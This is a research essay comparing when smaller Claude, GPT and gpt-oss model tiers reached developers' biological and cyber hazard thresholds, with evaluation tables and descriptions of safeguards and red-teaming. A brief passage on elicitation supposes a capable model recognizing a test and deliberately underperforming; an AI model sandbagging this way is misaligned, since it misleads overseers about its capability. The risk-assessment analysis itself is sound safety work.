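Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having shown that the model could give a novice significant help. It had run trials with human participants, automated tests, and red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model. According to a summary of the *System card* for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic could not rule out after these tests that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed under ASL-2.

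The classifications have remained precautionary. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote of Opus 5 that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. It applied the safeguards because Opus 5 was broadly more capable than earlier models it had already treated this way. Anthropic is a little firmer in the system card for Mythos 5.1, where it judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesize a known weapon.

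The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to think that the first classification was cautious, because novices with the best models of mid-2025 completed its core tasks no more often than novices without them. But Anthropic's threshold covers people with more training than many of the participants had. The dates in the table are best read as showing when Anthropic could no longer call a tier safe, which may be earlier than when it became dangerous.

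### Four months to Sonnet, another year to Haiku

Sonnet 4.5 reached the threshold about 4 months after Opus 4, and Haiku 5.5 reached it about 12 months after Sonnet 4.5. The lowest of these three tiers therefore reached it about 16.5 months after the highest.

The cut-off claim held in generation 4, when only the larger of the two models was at the threshold. By generation 4.5 only the smallest model was below it, and in generation 5.5 no model was. All three 5.5 models came out within about two weeks of each other, so the last row of the table compares models of nearly the same age.

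These lags depend on when Anthropic released each model. It released no Haiku model between October 15, 2025 and October 7, 2026. Haiku 4.5 was below the threshold about 5 months after Opus 4, and Haiku 5.5 was at the threshold 16.5 months after Opus 4. A Haiku-class model might have reached it at any time in between if Anthropic had trained one.

Alternatively, Haiku may have reached the threshold because it grew. Outsiders can't check this without parameter counts, but the model's lower price makes a large increase in size less likely. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists it at $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, compared with $1 for Haiku 4.5. The new model splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens, so the same input costs about one-eighth as much. Price is only a loose guide to size, though, and this one may reflect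 competition, since it exactly matches the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. To an attacker, the model's size matters less than the fact that the Haiku at the threshold is now much cheaper than the one that was below it a year earlier.

The secrecy about size also prevents a comparison with the densing law. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, 16.5 months is enough for

$$2^{16.5/3.5} \approx 26$$

so a record-setting small model could match a record-setting one 26 times larger. If Opus 4 had about 26 times as many parameters as Haiku 5.5, the biological threshold moved down at roughly the same rate as exam performance. If it had five times as many, the threshold moved more slowly. Either way, the Claude record refutes the stability claim for size tiers.

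### Haiku 4.5 compared with Sonnet 4

Haiku 4.5 is the most recent model in the table that Anthropic placed below the threshold, and the company published detailed scores to justify the decision. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says that Anthropic classified the model as ASL-2 because it poses "only limited risks" in the production of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Because the model belonged to a smaller class, Anthropic set out only to confirm that it didn't need ASL-3. It used automated tests, without human trials, expert red-teaming, or the testing by government partners that it had arranged for earlier models. But it tested several versions of the model, including some trained to help with any request, and reported the scores of the version that did best on most of the tests. This makes it less likely that refusals hid what the model could do.

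The main comparison was with Sonnet 4, a larger model that Anthropic had released under ASL-2 five months earlier. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, except in the last row.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.32 | 0.36 | |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.85 (Opus 4.1) |
| – sequence design | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.99 (Opus 4.1) |
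| – protocol design | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 (Opus 4.1) |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 | |
| – sequence design | 0.19 | 0.69 | |
| – protocol design | 0.87 | 0.84 | |
| ProtocolQA | 0.69 | 0.74 | |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 0.66 | 0.68 | |
| Cloning Scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 | |
| FigQA (reading scientific figures) | 0.49 | 0.40 | |
| DNA synthesis screening, criterion 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.97 (Sonnet 4.5) |
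| DNA synthesis screening, criterion 4 | 0.50 | | 0.42 (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 | |

Several scores break the expected order. Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 by 0.16 on the first long-form virology task and by 0.09 on reading figures. It also beat Sonnet 4 on one criterion of the screening test, which measures whether a model could get a DNA order past synthesis companies' checks. On another criterion, it scored higher than Sonnet 4.5, the larger model of the same generation, but still did not pass reliably.

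The two long-form tasks are the most informative, because Haiku 4.5 was well ahead of Sonnet 4 on one and far behind on the other. Each overall score equals the product of its two parts to within 0.01:

$$0.87 \times 0.88 \approx 0.77 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.19 \times 0.87 \approx 0.17$$

A model therefore needs both skills to score well. Haiku 4.5 wrote protocols slightly better than Sonnet 4 on both tasks, and slightly better than Opus 4.1 on the one where Anthropic compares them. Its low score of 0.17 on the second task came entirely from sequence design. Anthropic took this to mean that the model could not robustly design sequences, which seems fair, but the score does not indicate general weakness.

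Anthropic says Haiku 4.5 scored "clearly below" Sonnet 4 on three of the five biological evaluations. This is accurate for the second long-form task but overstates the difference on the other two, where the gaps were only 0.04 on the Virology Capabilities Test and 0.02 to 0.05 on the sequence, protocol and cloning questions. Haiku 4.5 performed about the same as Sonnet 4, with one large weakness. That description would support the same decision, because Sonnet 4 was also under ASL-2.

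Although Haiku 4.5 was below the threshold, it probably outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. It scored 0.32, compared with about 0.21 for experts, although Anthropic may have used a different set of questions. On the first long-form task, Haiku 4.5 scored closer to Opus 4.1, which was under ASL-3, than to Sonnet 4. A developer who relied on that task alone might well have classed Haiku 4.5 as above the threshold.

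Under ASL-2, preventing misuse depended more on the model's own refusals. Haiku 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.38% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, about the same as its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. Its lapses were mostly on scientific topics such as biological and radiological weapons, where it sometimes gave high-level answers, apparently treating the requests as academic. Anthropic judged these answers far too vague to help anyone cause harm, but said it was working to make refusals more consistent.

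### Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) presents Haiku 5.5 as the company's most capable small model to date. The model scored 1620 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional knowledge work, compared with 735 for Haiku 4.5 and 1840 for Sonnet 5.5. The smallest tier therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in one release. Its improvement in biology was part of this general jump.

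The table puts Haiku 5.5 beside the two larger models of its generation. Anthropic describes most of the biology results in words, without scores.

| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | treated as reached | treated as reached | treated as reached |
| Automated tests for CB-1 | equal to or above Sonnet 5, below Opus 5 | close to Opus 5.5 | similar to earlier CB-1 models |
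| Ability with novel weapons | between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | similar to Opus 5 or lower | similar to Mythos 5.1 |
| Novel weapons threshold (CB-2) | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| Biology safeguards | narrower | narrower | broader |
| Anthropic's capability index | well below Opus 5.5 | 167.93 | 169.12 |
| Multi-stage cyber operations | 3.3% | 46.1% | 67.6% |

For this threshold, the gap between the two larger tiers has almost disappeared. Sonnet 5.5 scores just below Opus 5.5 on the index, which combines many tests into one score, and close to it on three automated tests of help with known weapons. Haiku 5.5 is further back, but it roughly matched or beat Sonnet 5 on four such tests, a little over three months after Sonnet 5 came out. Anthropic already treated Sonnet 5 as CB-1, so treating Haiku 5.5 differently would have been hard to justify.

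As with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic based the CB-1 decision on automated tests, without human experts or participants, because the model was not at the frontier. Both Haiku classifications therefore rest on the same kind of evidence, which makes the change between them more credible. The comparison with Opus 4 is weaker because Anthropic also used human trials to classify that model. An automated test could overstate the danger if the model can answer the questions but can't guide a person through the work, or understate it if a patient user could get more out of the model than a fixed script does.

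The strangest result involves RNA, which carries genetic information in some viruses. On one part of one test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which are both more capable overall. However, it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. The test may be the RNA design task that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.8 in May 2026. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, calls that task the newest automated test for novel weapons.

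The previous Sonnet, Sonnet 5, also came closer to Opus 5 at prediction than at design. When models ranked candidate proteins that a laboratory had already measured, Sonnet 5 scored 41.3% and Opus 5 scored 48.0%. When they had to create proteins that met a set of requirements, Sonnet 5 scored 20.2% and Opus 5 scored 42.4%. A smaller model may come close to a larger one, or even pass it, at judging options that someone else supplies, while remaining much worse at coming up with its own. Two tests are not enough to establish this as a rule, but they suggest that a developer who tests a small model only on prediction will miss the effect that size still has on design.

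The gap between tiers is much larger in cybersecurity. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the figures in the last row of the table. Anthropic measured them with safeguards off and, for Haiku 5.5, on a pre-release version. In a separate test on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Haiku 5.5 ran code of its choosing in 4 of 410 attempts.

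Mistakes compounding over many steps probably explain some of this difference. If any mistake ended a 20-step operation, success rates of 3.3% and 67.6% would mean about 84% and 98% reliability per step. That gap would look much smaller on biology tests that ask for one answer at a time. A single label for the Haiku tier can't be right for both hazards, because the model is at Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons but far behind the other tiers at hacking. Anthropic therefore gave Haiku 5.5 somewhat lighter cyber safeguards than its other recent models, though they still block techniques such as penetration testing.

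Haiku 5.5 also shows why the filters matter. Overall, 99.71% of its responses were harmless with a near-final version of the system prompt for Anthropic's website. But it did worse than its predecessor in longer conversations about weapons when tested through the API without that prompt. These tests excluded extra production protections such as real-time monitoring. An open-weight version of Haiku 5.5 would have had only its own refusals, which users could have trained away.

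### Novel weapons and the broader safeguards

Anthropic has a higher threshold, CB-2, for models that could help develop novel weapons. A model reaches it by functionally replacing rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in such work. Anthropic has not classified any of the models in the table, or Mythos 5 or 5.1, as above this threshold.

The closest call so far was Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes its conclusion as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic has since revised the threshold, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated version, so judgments from before and after that month may not be strictly comparable.

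Capability with novel weapons follows the tiers more closely than help with known ones does. Among the 5.5 models, Opus is well ahead of Sonnet, and Sonnet is well ahead of Haiku. (The verbal rankings are not fully consistent. The Haiku 5.5 summary appears to place Sonnet 5.5 above Opus 5, while the Sonnet 5.5 summary places it level with Opus 5 or lower.) Both smaller models struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. Scarce experts are hardest to replace in that kind of work, so it makes sense that the larger tiers keep their lead there.

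Expert red-teamers found that even Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that these failures limit the model's ability to substitute for experts. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, mainly by comparing them with the larger models.

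The reliability of these judgments depends on the quality of the human testing. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the automated evaluations for novel weapons, and slightly beat it on some, but Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger. *Review of the CB risk determination* urges Anthropic to run more evaluations with people, develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and commission independent assessments. This advice would matter more for the Haiku tier if it approached the higher threshold, because Anthropic has done the least human testing on those models.

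The safeguards follow a similar order. All the CB-1 models have filters that detect and block attempts to get help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also restrict dual-use biology research, which could serve either good or harmful purposes. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives virology and toxicology as examples. Such restrictions hinder legitimate scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced false alarms by having Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring dual-use research. A developer who applied the broad filters to every tier would hinder users of models that add little to the danger.

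A model's tier name does not determine its safeguards. Opus 5 had the narrower set in July 2026, and Opus 5.5 had the broader one in September, after matching Mythos 5.1 on most evaluations of novel weapons. The broader safeguards first appeared on Fable 5 in June, so they took about three and a half months to move down one class, close to the four months that the CB-1 threshold took to get from Opus to Sonnet. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and Anthropic doesn't yet judge Sonnet 5.5 to need the broader set. Still, assuming that Sonnet or Haiku models will never reach the higher threshold repeats an assumption that failed for the lower one.

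## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6: which sizes OpenAI rates High and Critical

OpenAI's smaller and cheaper models have also reached its hazard thresholds, in cybersecurity as well as biology. In July 2026 the company rated all three sizes of its new GPT-5.6 family High in both domains. In September it rated a single model, GPT-6 Astra, at the next level, Critical, in cybersecurity. A cheaper model reached that level about eleven weeks later.

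### What High and Critical mean

The levels come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for models that could contribute to severe harm. The table paraphrases the definitions in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
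| Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a human | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |

In biology, High is close to Anthropic's CB-1, and Critical is close to its CB-2. OpenAI can release a model rated High only with safeguards that it judges sufficient. For Astra, the framework also required safeguards for use inside the company.

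### From leading models to small ones

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) and in cybersecurity in February 2026 (GPT-5.3-Codex). GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking were also High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 was the first release in which "smaller and faster members of a model family" were rated High in any category, which implies that none of its earlier mini and nano models were. Smaller models therefore received the rating about a year after the first High model in biology, and about five months after the first in cybersecurity.

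OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant High before GPT-5.6 came out, the first time it had done so for an Instant model. Terra and Luna were therefore the first small models rated High only if GPT-5.5 Instant was not a small model itself. Instant is more likely a speed class than a size class, with models that answer quickly because they reason less beforehand. *GPT-5.6*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, likewise treats Instant, Thinking and Pro as levels of one model and Sol, Terra and Luna as different sizes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, paying users got Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, with a slider for how much effort it spends.

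OpenAI doesn't publish parameter counts for these models, but it refers to the GPT-5.6 tiers as sizes. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists Sol at $5 per million input tokens, Terra at $2.50 and Luna at $1.

### How far apart Sol, Terra and Luna are

OpenAI measured the cybersecurity scores with reduced safeguards, so refusals should have had little effect on them. GPT-5.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI had already rated it High.

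| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 | Luna as a share of Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag (hacking puzzles) | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% | 88% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws) | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% | 69% |
| ExploitBench (progress toward an exploit) | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% | 45% |
| ExploitGym (complete exploits) | 33.7% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 37% |

The ordering claim holds on all four tests, and the gaps between successive models are fairly even. On ExploitGym, Terra scores 10.5 points below Sol, and Luna scores 10.8 points below Terra, so these scores show no unusually large jump from the smaller models to the largest.

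The gap between the sizes depends on the task. Luna does nearly as well as Sol on the capture-the-flag puzzles and scores about two thirds as high when it has to find a flaw in a large program. It does much worse on ExploitGym, where it has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, so a model that usually gets most of the way but never finishes scores zero. Capture-the-flag, where the sizes differ least, is the only test in the table with a High threshold. The sizes in a family are more likely to fall on the same side of a threshold when the threshold is based on a test like this.

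OpenAI uses four biology tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Three have thresholds at about the 80th percentile of human experts, and the threshold for the tacit knowledge test is the score the experts' most common answers would get. The table uses scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It gives the best GPT-5.6 score on each test and the scores of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed in September.

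| Test | High threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's charts for GPT-5.6 as showing Terra about level with GPT-5.5 in biology and Luna substantially weaker. In GPT-6, Luna trailed Sol by 10 points or less on every test and by 1.5 in virology. As with Claude, the tiers are closer together in biology than in cybersecurity.

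Terra's lead on tacit knowledge is doubtful evidence that a smaller model knew more. OpenAI counts refusals on that test as correct to avoid underestimating the models, so a model can score higher by refusing more often. The test also has only 60 questions, so each is worth 1.7 points.

### Whether measurement or caution put Luna at High

In biology, the rating applied to both Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), a system card for new versions of the two models, reports that each passed three of the four thresholds. But OpenAI calls the GPT-5.6 rating precautionary, because two of the tests may no longer distinguish between strong models and because laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to take this second possibility seriously, since models chosen for high scores on such tests did not clearly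 help novices.

GPT-6 Luna's rating relies more on caution. It passed only two of the four thresholds, and its margin on TroubleshootingBench was 2.2 points, or about three of the 156 questions. GPT-6 Sol also passed only two, but it missed the tacit knowledge threshold by less than one question. OpenAI rated both models High, as it had their predecessors.

OpenAI says Luna reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity. The capture-the-flag result supports this, but other results are weaker. The August version of Luna fell below the threshold on CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. It also completed 8 of 13 simulated network attacks, compared with 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. Luna is probably near the threshold, and a developer with a less cautious rule could have rated it below High.

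Sol received much more testing than the smaller models, Terra and Luna. The outside evaluators whose results OpenAI reports, including SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute, tested only Sol. OpenAI also used Sol to rule out a Critical rating for the whole family. It gave Sol days to look for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Sol found credible memory errors and gained some control over the programs, but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI then ruled out Critical for Terra and Luna because they were smaller and did worse on easier tests, the same reasoning it had used for its smaller gpt-oss model.

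Using the ordering claim this way is reasonable because Sol led by a wide margin on every exploitation test. It would be less reliable in OpenAI's third category, AI self-improvement, which covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. Terra beat Sol on two of the four tests in the launch announcement, including one on speeding up the training of a small language model, where Terra scored 14.5% and Sol 9.7%.

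### A smaller model that works longer

Because scores like these depend on test-time compute, OpenAI plots results across levels of reasoning effort. On ExploitGym, which researchers at UC Berkeley created with OpenAI and other laboratories, OpenAI found that all three sizes of GPT-5.6 scored higher when they reasoned more. When the models used similar numbers of output tokens, Sol was still ahead, while Terra scored close to GPT-5.5 and Luna close to GPT-5.4.

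Sol's ExploitGym scores allow a rough comparison between the effects of working time and model size. Sol scored 24.9% with two hours per challenge and 33.7% with six. That 8.8-point gain is almost as large as the 10.5-point gap between Terra's 23.2% and Sol's six-hour score. It is unclear whether Terra had two hours or six, so it came within two points of Sol's two-hour score either in the same time or in three times as long. Luna reached only half of Sol's two-hour score.

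Luna's low price might seem to make up for this. An attacker can buy five Luna attempts for the price of one from Sol, if each attempt uses the same number of tokens. If every attempt had an independent 12.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the five would succeed is

$$1-(1-0.124)^5 \approx 48\%$$

which is better than Sol's 33.7%. But attempts at the same problem are not independent. A model that lacks a needed skill will fail every time, and one that has it may succeed at once. The simulated network attacks show this effect. OpenAI gave the models 16 tries at each scenario and counted one success as a pass, yet Luna still failed three scenarios that Sol passed. For example, one of them required reverse engineering a program to break into a web server. Repetition makes a small model more dangerous on tasks it can sometimes do, but it doesn't necessarily move it up a tier.

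More effort can also outweigh a newer generation. GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym when both used similar numbers of tokens. But the older model could use many more tokens productively, and its best score was 30.3%, compared with 22.1% for the newer one. (OpenAI had reported 33.7% for the older model in July, so a difference of three points between two reports means little.)

### GPT-6 Astra at Critical

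On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for an upcoming model called Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 as its first model at that level. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction.

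OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and rated both High in cybersecurity but below Critical. The table compares them with GPT-6 Astra, whose ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores are from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| Internal version of ExploitBench with recent flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
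| SEC-Bench Pro | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The first two rows show very different gaps between Astra and Sol. ExploitBench uses older flaws, and OpenAI suspects the models saw some of them in training. The internal version uses flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded on those almost six times as often as Sol, and Luna never succeeded. A developer who relied on the public benchmark might have concluded that Sol was only slightly behind.

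The cut-off claim held for this generation and this hazard, and the exact threshold hardly mattered. On Sandbox Bench, which has 22 software targets such as parsers and network proxies, any threshold from 2 to 10 successes would have separated Astra from the others. Earlier cases, such as the Llama scores on WMDP, had no similar gap near the top.

Astra's lead did not extend to the most advanced biology. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol four tests for the Critical level in biology, and both scored below every threshold. Sol was slightly ahead on two of them, including predicting whether variants of a viral shell would assemble properly (0.534 against 0.528, with the threshold at 0.600). Treating Astra as the dangerous model and Sol as the safe one would have been right for hacking, but these tests give little basis for doing so in biology.

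GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI post-trained for security work, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It also produced working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software. The post-training added about 6 points to Astra's ExploitGym score, much less than the 20-point gap between GPT-6 Sol and Astra. Tier therefore mattered more than post-training on this test, although in persuasion post-training could matter more than a large increase in scale.

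### GPT-6.2 Sol eight weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 and rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Sol therefore went from below Critical to Critical in eight weeks, reaching that level about eleven weeks after Astra.

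In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15% of the cost per task. Both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity. An overall score doesn't measure hacking ability, and the gap between GPT-6 Sol and Astra had been much larger on fresh exploits than on familiar ones. Still, when a cheaper model matches an earlier Critical model on general benchmarks, its developer has good reason to test it for Critical capability, whatever its tier.

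As with Claude, these intervals depend on release dates, and the new Sol may be larger than the old one. But a release rule based on product classes would still use the tier name, and it would have been wrong within two months.

OpenAI now separates the top tier from the rest in a different category, AI self-improvement, where it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. Terra's results compared with those of GPT-5.6 Sol are a reason not to assume that this cut-off will last longer than the previous one.

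### Different safeguards under the same rating

OpenAI's protections can differ between models with the same rating. All three GPT-5.6 models have two layers of monitoring. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a second model then reasons about whether the content is dangerous and blocks it if so. Sol and Terra, but not Luna, also have activation classifiers, which track patterns inside the model as it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it.

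OpenAI found that the three models responded safely to severe biology requests at similar rates (94.3% for Sol, 95.0% for Terra and 94.6% for Luna). Luna has fewer external checks because OpenAI judges it less capable. Even on the larger models, the checks miss some high-risk content. In a deliberately difficult test, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content.

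When Sol's cyber filters block a request, OpenAI also lets the user retry it on a less capable model. This spares legitimate users some frustration, and it makes sense if the weaker model adds less danger. It would be harder to justify if the fallback were nearly as capable as Sol, as Terra is on some tests.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna kept the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 namesakes, while Astra received stricter ones. OpenAI encrypts Astra's stored parameters and monitors its tool use for actions it takes without authorization. At launch, ordinary users could have Astra review code for flaws but not create exploits, and OpenAI planned to let a group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work first. GPT-6 Cyber has the same Critical rating as Astra but is meant for exploit research, so OpenAI initially limited access to selected customers in its Daybreak Red program. The rating determines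 how much protection OpenAI must provide, and the company then decides for each model whether to restrict what the model will do or who can use it.

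## gpt-oss and Gemini Flash: clearing smaller models on a larger model's results

OpenAI relied partly on tests of the larger Sol when it ruled out a Critical rating for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Anthropic reasoned similarly about novel weapons for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Both inferred that if the larger model is below a threshold, the smaller ones must be too. This inference saves a lot of work because expert red-teaming and human trials are slow and expensive. OpenAI also used it for its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google used it for several Flash models.

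### What the inference needs

Let *c*_L be the larger model's capability on some hazard, *c*_S the smaller model's, and *T* the threshold. If the smaller model could never beat the larger one, *c*_L < *T* would be enough. But small models do sometimes come out ahead, so a careful developer allows for a reversal of up to some amount ε:

$$c_S \le c_L + \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c_L + \varepsilon < T \quad \Rightarrow \quad c_S < T$$

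The larger model therefore has to be below the threshold by more than any plausible reversal. Several things can make ε large.

A small model may overtake a larger one in the same family in areas where the developer has trained it on newer text or tuned it for a particular job. In 2025 a Google spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", according to Fortune. A governance expert objected that versions tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model they came from.

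Another problem is unequal elicitation. The larger model's score is a ceiling for the smaller one only if testers elicited the larger model's full capability. Llama 3.1 8B became at least as persuasive as an older GPT-4o once researchers added a reward model, so GPT-4o's score without one would not have been a ceiling. A capable model might also recognize a test and do badly on purpose, and the developer would then underestimate every size in the family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility in its chemical and biological assessment.

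The larger model also has to be at least as capable as the smaller ones in each hazard domain. Terra beat Sol on two tests of AI self-improvement, and Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 at predicting the properties of RNA, although Terra and Haiku 5.5 were weaker overall.

### Two sizes of gpt-oss, one set of danger tests

OpenAI published the weights of both gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025. The figures below are from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

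| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8B | 20.9B | 5.6 |
| Active parameters | 5.1B | 3.6B | 1.4 |
| Memory needed | 80 GB | 16 GB | 5 |
| Training time on H100 chips | 2.1 million hours | just over 0.2 million hours | almost 10 |

The last row suggests that the two models were trained on different amounts of text. By the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*, with *N* as the active parameters, training both on the same amount would take only 1.4 times as much compute for the larger model, but it took almost ten times as many chip-hours. Unless the larger model used the chips far less efficiently, it must have trained on several times as much text. This strengthens the case for clearing the 20b on the larger model's results, since the 20b had both fewer parameters and less training.

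OpenAI ran its biology and cybersecurity tests on the 120b, including versions it had trained to be as dangerous as possible in each domain. This training simulated a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) focuses on the 120b because it was the more capable of the two models. For the 20b, OpenAI reported general benchmarks and tests of default behavior, such as how often it refused harmful requests. One of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, is also among OpenAI's tests for self-improvement. These results don't measure how dangerous an attacker could make the 20b in biology or cybersecurity.

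The general benchmarks do give some idea of whether the order was reliable. These are the scores at the highest reasoning setting, in percent:

| Benchmark | 120b | 20b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025), with tools | 97.9 | 98.7 | −0.8 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4 | 60.7 | 1.7 |
| Expert questions (HLE), no tools | 14.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| Expert questions (HLE), with tools | 19.0 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
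| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond), no tools | 80.1 | 71.5 | 8.6 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond), with tools | 80.9 | 74.2 | 6.7 |
| Difficult health conversations (HealthBench Hard) | 30.0 | 10.8 | 19.2 |

The 20b did about as well as the 120b in mathematics and software but worse on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the 20b answered 6.7% correctly and the 120b 16.8%. This fits Li's finding that recall depends on total parameters, and it means the larger model's lead was probably much more reliable in biology than in hacking. Tools narrowed the knowledge gap, though, and an attacker can add them.

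Reasoning effort mattered more than size on some tests. Without tools, the 20b scored 91.7% on AIME 2025 at its highest effort setting, above the 120b's 80.0% at medium. OpenAI used the highest setting when it tested the 120b for dangerous capabilities. Results at medium effort would have been a poor upper bound for the 20b.

### How far below the threshold the 120b was

In biology, the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to be dangerous beat o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse on the other internal tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, the two were about level on average. The 120b's main weakness was finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it stayed below the expert baseline. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so it judged the 120b to be below High too.

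OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking scored at or near the level of the released 120b model. The version trained to be dangerous was generally the strongest open model, but often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other developers' models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

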